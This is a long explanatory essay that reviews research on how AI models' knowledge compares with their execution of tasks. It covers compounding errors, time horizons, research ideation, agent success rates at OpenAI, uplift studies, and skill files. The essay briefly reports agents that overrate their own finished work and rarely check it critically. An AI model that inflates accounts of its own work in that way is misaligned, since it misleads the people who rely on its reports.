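| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has even odds of finishing a task of 69 steps. For an 80% chance of success, the task can have at most 22 steps. Raising the agent's accuracy to 99.9% makes both task lengths about ten times longer, although a test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

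Because errors compound over a long task, a steady error rate can look like a sudden loss of ability. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. A player who understands the puzzle equally well at every size, and makes each move correctly 99% of the time, would solve it with five disks 73% of the time, with seven disks 28%, with eight disks 8%, and with ten disks almost never.

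### Following a plan that somebody else supplies

The Tower of Hanoi was at the centre of a dispute in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers tested pairs of models that were similar except that one reasoned at length before answering. They used four kinds of puzzle and made each one harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or travellers. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest ones. Models given the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi still failed at about the same number of disks. The researchers took the collapse as a sign of a fundamental limit.

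The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argues that the scoring confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out every move. A Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, which may be more than a model can write in one answer. Some of the other puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them. Models did much better when asked for a short program that would print the moves.

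The reply is right that the impossible puzzles should not have counted. If somebody just wants the puzzle solved, an agent that writes and runs a correct program has solved it. But the program doesn't show whether the model can follow a long procedure itself, which is what Apple tested. That ability still matters for work that a short program can't do. A bookkeeping agent, for example, can leave the addition to a spreadsheet, but it has to judge for itself what each payment was for.

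Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment that avoids most of these problems. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied both the knowledge and the plan. Each answer was a single number, so limits on answer length could not explain a failure.

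Researchers tested open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), without letting them reason first. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Larger models went much longer without a mistake than smaller ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

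Compounding explains only part of this decline, because the models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in the history the models saw. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to continue text tends to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Very large models stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns when their history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors.

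The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. They were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Telling ordinary models to check their work did not fully solve the problem, but deleting earlier turns helped. An engineer can therefore reduce the effect by controlling which earlier turns stay in an agent's context, though an agent on a real job often needs those turns.

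Finally, the researchers gave leading models a long list of words at once and looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column below applies the compounding formula to their results.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
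| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini's, yet their implied accuracy per step differs by less than 0.2 percentage points. These percentages are only a rough guide, because a model can add the numbers in groups instead of going through the list one word at a time. Sinha and colleagues also warn that success on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where an agent has many more actions to choose from and may have several good plans. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests.

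### Whether the limit is architectural

Zhang attributes the gap between explanation and execution to the transformer, the network design behind these language models. He argues that a model's internal representation of a symbol mixes all the contexts in which it has appeared, so "9.11" is never purely a number. He also argues that the layers that produce new values can only approximate exact operations such as subtraction, and that training to predict text doesn't connect a description of a method with the computation needed to carry it out. He concludes that more data, larger models and better prompts won't close the gap.

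His analysis covers models that work without tools or written-out reasoning, and the newer evidence partly supports him on those models. In the tests by Sinha and colleagues, even very large models could not do more than six additions when they had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, failed at four additions.

But DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed over 100. The two have the same architecture, so the architecture alone can't have set the limit. R1 differs in its training and in having the chance to write out intermediate steps. Zhang cites a proof that such steps let a transformer solve problems it could not solve in a single pass, but he thinks they get around the limit without removing it. That distinction is reasonable when studying how networks compute, but it matters less when assessing what a model can do, since developers now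 build this way of working into their models.

The experiments also count against his claim that descriptions can't guide execution. When Okcu and colleagues gave their model the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision, its next action followed the borrowed text. Editing the internal activity from which they could decode its beliefs had much less effect. In this model, at least, the written reasoning helped determine the action. Oota and colleagues' work also suggests that plans can guide execution, because enforcing them improved results without any change to the network.

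Zhang expected reasoning models to face similar constraints but left testing this to future work. Judging by the evidence since then, his explanation fits models that answer immediately, but not language models in general. He may still be right that language models only approximate exact arithmetic. At 99.99% accuracy per step, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 10,000 additions, far more than a pocket calculator makes, though an agent with tools can use a calculator instead.

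### Deciding without the robot arm

Physical work allows decisions to be separated from execution more literally. StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes such a test with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The researchers ran five episodes of each task, 210 in all, under three conditions.

In one condition, the model could move objects without the arm. It still had to look at the scene, choose an object and specify each point along its path. The simulator then moved the object, stopped it if it hit something and let it settle under gravity. The model succeeded in 76.2% of episodes this way, compared with 22.5% when it had to control the arm through the benchmark's standard software. It usually picked the right object and destination, but the arm missed the grasp by a few millimetres, dropped the object or hit the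 rim of a container.

The gap was widest on tasks where small errors matter most. Success fell from 65.0% without the arm to 2.5% with it on tasks that require precision, and from 70.0% to 7.5% on long tasks.

The third condition used Auriga, the company's own scaffold. Auriga shows the model a preview of each movement while the simulation is paused, then checks the movement against tolerances the model set. If the arm strays too far, Auriga stops it and reports the size of the error, and the model decides how to continue. With Auriga, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59.2% of episodes, recovering 36.7 of the 53.7 percentage points lost to the arm, or 68.3%.

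These figures probably overstate how much of the failure was purely physical. The model used medium reasoning effort with the standard software and high effort in the other two conditions, so the extra reasoning may explain some of the difference. Comparing Auriga with free movement of objects is cleaner because both used high effort, and the model scored 17 points lower with the arm. The model also has fewer decisions to make when it moves objects without the arm, such as where to grip a mug. Even then, it failed in almost a quarter of episodes, so poor decisions also contributed to its failures.

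StellarEdge AI developed Auriga over 13 rounds on the same benchmark, which may have inflated its results. The company says the scaffold contains nothing specific to any task. In support of this, the same version succeeded in 73.2% of 250 episodes on a different benchmark, set in simulated kitchens. However, all of these results come from simulation, and a real robot would also have to deal with worn parts, unreliable sensors and objects that break.

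### From errors per step to time horizons

METR's time horizons measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The agent's half-life is then its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

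This model gives a fixed ratio between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than this. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, METR estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about four. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports a ratio of roughly five across models. In the newer estimates below, which Metavert took from METR's data file in October 2026, the ratio ranges from about four to ten.

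| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | – | – | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |

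The margins of error are wide, and occasional failures on very easy tasks inflate some of the ratios. Without those failures, Opus 4.6's ratio would be between four and five. Still, every model in the table has a ratio above 3.1.

Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that used a more flexible formula:

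P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here t is the length of the task in human time and λ sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is between a sixth and a seventh of the 50% horizon, which is much closer to the measured ratios.

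Estimates for very reliable work depend heavily on the choice of formula. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes if its failure rate were constant, but less than 40 seconds with a k of 0.6. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than Ord's newer formula and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody yet knows how long a task these agents can do with 99% reliability.

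Ord suggests that the failure rate may fall because some tasks are easier than others of the same length, rather than because agents recover from their mistakes. An agent fails the hard tasks early, so the ones still running after an hour are mostly those it was always likely to finish. METR's repeated runs support this explanation, since models usually succeed at a given task every time or fail every time.

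Recovering from mistakes would still let an agent complete much longer tasks. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired mistake. It then has even odds of completing 693 steps instead of 69. Self-conditioning has the opposite effect, because each mistake left in the record makes the next one more likely.

An agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. Auriga could report a missed grasp because it measured where the arm had gone, and a programmer's agent can find mistakes by running the tests. The bookkeeping agent that overlooked the law firm's $23,500 error had no such signal because its two records agreed.

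## Designing research and doing it

An accountant can check a model's books against the correct balances, but a new research question has no known answer. Until somebody runs the experiments, researchers judge a proposal by how promising it looks, so good writing can lead them to overrate a weak idea.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how accurate such first impressions are in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They had experienced researchers carry out a model's ideas, so a disappointing result could not come from an agent losing track of the task or misusing a tool.

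### Ideas before and after the experiments

The experiment builds on an earlier one by the same group at Stanford University, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* More than 100 researchers in language technology took part. Some 49 wrote ideas, 79 reviewed ideas, and some did both. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written an idea. The model's ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Every idea proposed a new way to prompt language models, for example to reduce social bias or improve their mathematics, and had to be feasible within three months.

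The reviewers rated the model's ideas as significantly more novel than the experts' ideas. On average, they also found the model's ideas more exciting and expected them to work better. But that expectation was only a forecast, and one reviewer of a model's idea said the outcome was "pretty hard to predict".

For the follow-up, 43 researchers each turned one idea into a finished project. They named their preferred topics, and the organisers randomly assigned each of them an idea on one of those topics. Nineteen worked on an expert's idea and 24 on a model's. They spent an average of 103 hours on the project, then handed in their code and a short paper. Fifty-eight experts reviewed the projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from, and each project received four or five reviews. The table shows the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

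| | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The average effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for the model's ideas and only slightly, from 4.83 to 4.78, for the experts' ideas. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures.

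The design rules out several other explanations. Random assignment kept the researchers from picking the better ideas, and blind review kept the panel from marking a project down because a model had thought of it. Comparing each idea's scores before and after accounts for some ideas being better from the start. A stricter second panel should have lowered both groups' scores by about the same amount.

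Poor execution of the model's ideas is also an unlikely cause. The reviewers gave both groups almost the same score for following the original idea (6.48 for the experts' ideas and 6.42 for the model's) and the same score for code quality. Researchers could change experimental details, such as which dataset to use, but not the method. They made about three changes per project in each group.

Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. Si and colleagues say that one stopped because the idea was too vague and the others stopped for personal reasons. People working on the model's ideas spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for the experts' ideas. They may have made less effort, or the ideas may have needed less work.

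After execution, the experts' ideas scored higher on every measure, but with each idea counted once, none of the differences is statistically significant. When Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, the experts' ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. However, reviews of the same project are not independent, so the first analysis is more trustworthy. The safer conclusion is that the model's ideas had a clear lead before execution and lost it afterward, not that the experts' ideas proved better.

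### Why the scores fell

Part of the drop came from plans that were too expensive. The model often proposed having experts or native speakers rate a large number of outputs. Such a plan was a major reason reviewers were excited about one idea, which was about adapting answers to different cultures. The researcher who carried it out had another language model rate the outputs instead, and a reviewer of the finished project criticised the lack of human ratings. Six of the model's ideas lost a human study in this way, while none of the experts' did. But leaving out those six did not change the main results.

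A larger part seems to come from what reviewers could see. When they read only a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work and asked how interesting that would be. When they read about a finished project, they checked whether the method had worked. They also noticed problems that had not come up in reviews of the proposals, such as missing comparisons with existing methods or high computing costs. One model-generated idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", turned out to be little better than prompting a model to show empathy.

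Reviewers held the experts' ideas to the same higher standard, and the overall score for those ideas also fell, by 0.63 points. But their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness hardly changed, so the experts' proposals had given a more accurate impression of the ideas. One plausible reason is that experts tend to propose methods that their own experience suggests will work, whereas a model can write a convincing proposal from having read many others. The study did not test this explanation.

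Experts also could not reliably pick the best individual ideas by reading the proposals. In most cases, scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated. For the model's ideas, excitement scores before and after execution were moderately negatively correlated, so the proposals reviewers found most exciting tended to produce less exciting projects.

These results cover 43 projects in one kind of research, and the model used is more than two years old. Prompting techniques are easy to try, and results might differ for ideas that require new data or large training runs. Current models may also write better ideas. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, but the study is still a good reason to distrust ratings of research ideas that nobody has tried.

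### Letting the results change the idea

The comparison was also somewhat artificial, because researchers rarely carry out their first idea unchanged. Li and Chen traced how eight real projects developed in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). In each project, the decisive change came from a specific experimental result or paper.

In one project, researchers tried to train a model to describe tables in words, using only a few hundred examples. They started with a network that switches between copying words from the table and composing its own. Their first experiments showed that a few examples were enough to teach the network to copy but not to write fluently. They kept the copying half and replaced the other with a model that had already learned to write from a large body of text. They could not easily have told from their first proposal which half needed replacing.

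Li and Chen also compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the text preferred the untested version in ten of the 26 pairs, and access to the literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites might be better, but the judge could not know which changes the researchers had made because an experiment forced them to.

Si and another group of colleagues then built software that turns a model's idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a score, which they described in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026). They used the scores in two ways. In an evolutionary search, the model was given the results of earlier ideas and proposed variations on the successful ones. The search found methods that beat the starting points for both pretraining and later training of language models. They also used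 the scores to train the model that proposed the ideas, through reinforcement learning. Its average idea improved, but its best ideas did not, because it settled on simple changes that reliably worked.

The search works because it tests each idea with an experiment instead of relying on a reader's judgment. It needs experiments that are practical to repeat many times and that produce a number worth improving. Much AI research meets both conditions, which is one reason to expect models to do better there than in fields where one experiment takes a year.

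### What agents finish at OpenAI

The most detailed figures on everyday research work come from the AI companies themselves. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete tasks for OpenAI's researchers without human help. The table gives the figures as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

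| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in only 25% when they wrote code to run finished models and serve them to users.

OpenAI cannot measure these rates as directly as a benchmark would, because ordinary work has no answer key. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September report, describes its earlier method. An AI agent reviewed records of tasks that researchers had delegated and classified them as successes or failures where it could. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and grouped the rest by the estimated time a person would need. It updated the method for the November comparison, so the figures from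 the two reports are not directly comparable.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably favours work that can be checked. If an agent repairs a broken script, the script either runs or crashes, but the record may never show whether a research direction it suggested was good. The classifier can also make mistakes, for instance by counting a task as finished because nobody complained.

In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon can still save its user a lot of time, but it has not shown that it could do the work unaided.

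OpenAI acknowledges that the increase since March is also hard to interpret because researchers decide what to delegate, and they change those choices as they learn what agents are good at. Suppose, to simplify, that researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, and that agents' success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. If monitoring made up 10% of the tasks, the overall success rate would be 30%. If it grew to 40% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 47%, even though the agents had not improved.

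This possibility has some support, because monitoring was one of the uses that grew notably between January and August. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which would tend to hide real improvement. The published figures don't show which effect was larger. Sorting tasks by length helps only partly, since tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty. Giving the March and October models the same set of old tasks would be a cleaner test.

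Some evidence of better execution doesn't depend on the classifier. OpenAI says that agents are particularly good at fixing problems with its research software. Several teams held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The number of posts in a main help channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to.

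*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that the OpenAI researchers interviewed criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. This hypothetical trade suggests that researchers find the agents very useful despite their complaints.

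The Rundown AI also reports that Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude had to complete most of it from a broad request, under human supervision. Claude itself provided some of the ratings. The figure measures how much of the work people hand over, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's rate of unaided success.

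### How much faster people work

A company that wants faster research may care more about uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model's help, than about what an agent finishes alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that avoids the problem of changing tasks by giving everyone the same job, which was to make a model fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours of their own active working time.

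People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. The task is also nearly ideal for an agent, which can check whether each change helped by timing the result. METR calls the note unpolished, and a pilot on one task isn't enough to estimate the speed-up for research in general.

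The evidence for a whole company is less direct. In a separate assessment published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. As The Rundown AI notes, this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic blacked out much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The improvement also may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

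### Choosing the next experiment and judging an idea

Complaints about a model's judgment are hard to test when the model also writes the code, because a programming mistake can make a good experiment fail. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated judgment from coding by setting eight open-ended AI research tasks in which the model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Si and colleagues had used human researchers for a similar purpose, but a coding agent can run many more experiments, and the model can use each result to choose the next one.

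Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute, so it matched the best expert with less than half the compute. They also found that models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Models did much worse on METR's tests of judgment, which Kinniment and colleagues published a month later. Opus 5.5 was among the newer models that earned only a borderline grade for designing evaluations, and METR's staff found no model's designs useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised to see models do worse on open-ended tasks.

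The tasks probably explain most of the difference. A better model can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5.5 appears in both sets of results. In TasteVal, the model runs an experiment, sees the result and can drop an idea that isn't working. A model scoring a philosophical argument gets no such feedback, so if it overlooks a bad premise at the start, it is unlikely to discover the mistake later in the task.

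The designer of an evaluation also has to decide what is worth measuring. A test that runs perfectly is still useless if the result wouldn't change anybody's mind, or if a model could pass without having the ability in question. METR's staff know which questions they need answered and which designs have failed before. They learned some of this through practice and seldom wrote it down, so a model may do badly partly because it lacks information its judges have. One way to test this would be to give the model METR's records of abandoned evaluations.

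The standards differ too. TasteVal compares a model with people on the same task, while METR's staff asked whether a design was useful to them. Many designs by human experts might also fail that test. No group of people designed evaluations under the same conditions, so the result shows that the models' work was not good enough for METR, but not how far behind people they were. Similarly, a lead in compute efficiency need not mean better judgment in every sense, because a person who can think of only a few experiments in a day has less reason to save computing than to save time.

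Both results can be right. Current models seem to be very good at finding the next useful experiment when they have a clear goal and quick results, and much weaker at deciding whether a goal or an argument is good. This fits OpenAI's September report, in which high-level planning accounted for a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and people still set priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. But that is weak evidence about ability, because people may keep such decisions for themselves even when a model could make them.

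The trend in judgment is also harder to track than the trend in METR's time horizons. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers, expects this to remain true of work that is hard to verify. Experts have to read and grade the output for each new measurement, and their standards may change as they get used to better work.

### When the argument is the finished work

Most of these difficulties don't arise in mathematics, because a complete proof is itself the finished research. In most fields, a research proposal describes work that somebody still has to do. In 2026, models settled some famous open problems in mathematics.

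One of them was the Jacobian conjecture. It concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. This is easy to see with one variable, because the only polynomials with a constant nonzero slope are straight lines, such as y = 2x + 3, and one can always solve for x.

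By July 2026, a counterexample found with the model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check a counterexample, a mathematician calculates the map's Jacobian determinant to confirm that it is constant, then looks for two different inputs that give the same output. Two such inputs show that the map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to both. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. The hard part was finding the example, and mathematicians could verify it without having to be convinced that the model's method was sound.

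Other theorems need a longer check. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the famous P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The result concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

determinant = ad − bc

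permanent = ad + bc

For larger grids, the determinant and the permanent are both sums over every way of choosing one number from each row and column, and they differ only in their plus and minus signs. A grid with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10^18 such choices. The determinant of that grid can be computed in only a few thousand operations, because the signs make it possible to simplify the grid row by row. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, since the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

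No example could prove the theorem, because it rules out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of, so a reader has to check the whole argument. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. People then only have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem they care about, which is much less work than checking the proof line by line.

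A proof checker provides the reliable training signal that most other research lacks. It also makes pass@k the relevant measure, since one correct proof in a thousand attempts is enough to establish a theorem.

This contrast is limited because both results answer questions that mathematicians had posed decades earlier and already agreed were important. The results are much weaker evidence that a model can choose good new questions or invent a concept that other mathematicians will want to use. Those tasks are closer to what models had to do when METR asked them to design evaluations.

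Mathematical writing that nobody has checked can also contain ordinary mistakes. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and other work that depended on it. It revised 14 more the same day and made further corrections later in the month. A wrong sign is easy to miss in a long, fluent argument, but this one was found within a day. By comparison, the projects that Si and colleagues organised took about 100 hours each to show whether an idea worked.

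## Acquiring job skills

An employer needs a job skill week after week, whereas a theorem has to be proved only once. A bookkeeper who has learned a firm's accounts closes them faster and with fewer mistakes than in her first month, and she can use most of what she learned at her next firm. A language model can explain how to learn such a skill. To show that it has acquired one itself, it has to do better than before on tasks it hasn't seen, and the improvement has to last.

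### The steps of learning a skill

A learner has to notice what she can't do, find material, practise, get feedback, keep what she learned and apply it to new cases. A model can give sensible advice on every step of learning bookkeeping, such as taking a mock exam, working through old ledgers and having an accountant mark the results. But agents carry out some of these steps much better than others.

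Language models are poor at noticing their own shortcomings. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, reports that agents doing freelance projects tended to overrate their work and rarely looked at it critically. The testers therefore added a second agent that opened the finished files, checked them against the client's brief and sent the work back for revision. This improved the results, which suggests that models can find some faults when that is their only task.

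Agents can search the web for material, but they have more trouble choosing what to use. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) gave agents files of expert instructions for their tasks. The agents did best when told to open the right files, worse when they had to decide for themselves, and worse still when the researchers added other files. One model, Kimi, opened the files far more often than its competitors but did not do better as a result.

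Practice and feedback work well when a program can score each attempt. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to teach a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, to complete Python functions. Opus 4.5 first tested Gemma, which got none of 20 problems right. It then found a public collection of programming examples, wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test, and started training Gemma on about 203,000 of them. The training ran out of time, so Opus 4.5 started again with 20,000 examples, after which Gemma solved 28.7% of the problems. A last round with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%.

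The agent recovered from a bad decision because the timer and the test gave it clear signals, but it reacted late. The first training run had used almost six hours by the time it stopped, and its progress display showed an estimated nine hours remaining.

### Where a model keeps what it learns

In that run, Gemma gained the new skill. Opus 4.5 hadn't changed, and a new session would have started with no memory of the six wasted hours. A model can keep what it learns in its context, in written notes, in a stored memory or in its neural network.

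The context is the text a model reads while it works. If a user pastes in three correctly classified invoices, the model will usually classify a similar one the same way. The examples work immediately, but their effect ends with the session. Written notes, such as skill files, last longer. A skill file is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts and templates, that an agent opens when a task needs it. People can read and correct the file, and a different model can use it.

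A scaffold can also store records of earlier sessions and retrieve those that seem relevant, such as a note that one supplier always sends its invoices twice. This takes less effort than writing instructions, but the search may return the wrong record or none.

Examples, notes and memories all work by adding to what the model reads. Further training changes the network itself, so the model can use what it learned without being shown it again. However, training takes many examples or a reliable way to score attempts, and nobody can directly delete one bad lesson from the network.

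### Skill files written by people and by agents

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skill files help agents on 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Most of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours, and a program grades each result as pass or fail. Agents attempted each task three times without skill files and three times with files written by people. The files could contain expertise for a kind of problem but not the answer to the task.

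With human-written files, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations of model and scaffold improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

One task was to use river flow records to identify places at risk of flooding. Without a skill file, agents improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. They passed 68.5% of the time with a file that contained the US Geological Survey's standard method, a probability distribution called Log-Pearson Type III, and the exact function calls. Current models could probably explain this distribution if asked, so agents may have needed the file mainly to know when to use it. That would be another case of the knowing-doing gap.

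The average gain is probably larger than an ordinary user would see, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks where the files made no measurable difference and chose files from the top quarter for quality. Even so, the files lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes because they led the agent to use an overly complicated method.

Giving a worker a good manual is a form of teaching. To test whether agents could do without that teaching, Li and colleagues had them write their own skill files. One agent read the task and, without solving it, wrote instructions for that type of work. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those instructions. The table shows the pass rates for the three combinations they tested this way.

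| Model and scaffold | No skill files | Files written by the agent | Files written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with their own instructions than with none. The benchmark's first results also showed a loss, but a much smaller one. *SoK* (2026) reports that it averaged 1.3 points, while human-written files produced an average gain of 16.2 points.

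Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the records of individual runs. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs they audited, the second agent never opened or mentioned the instructions. This explains why the files didn't help, but not the loss of more than 11 points. Missing runs could account for at most about three of those points, so something else in the setup probably did harm.

In Claude Code, both agents worked in the same environment, and writing the instructions sometimes took up the whole run. On one task, the first agent produced a correct 3D file but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task, and the second agent never delivered anything.

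Some of the instructions were also wrong. For a task to calculate the mass of a scanned object, an agent wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and built the conversion into a script. Later runs used the script without checking it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written file contained a warning against this assumption. The task was less clear than it should have been, and the maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, but a careful worker would still have checked the units.

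The agents' clearest success, on a web design task, is no better evidence of learning. The first agent had inspected the same page that the test would grade and listed the components to fix, so its list gave the answers for that one page.

The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can write useful instructions before it has practised, which is seldom how people learn a job. *SkillGenBench* (2026) also points out that the agents wrote their files after seeing the task and used them immediately. A better test of reusable learning would have the agent write its files before it sees the tasks.

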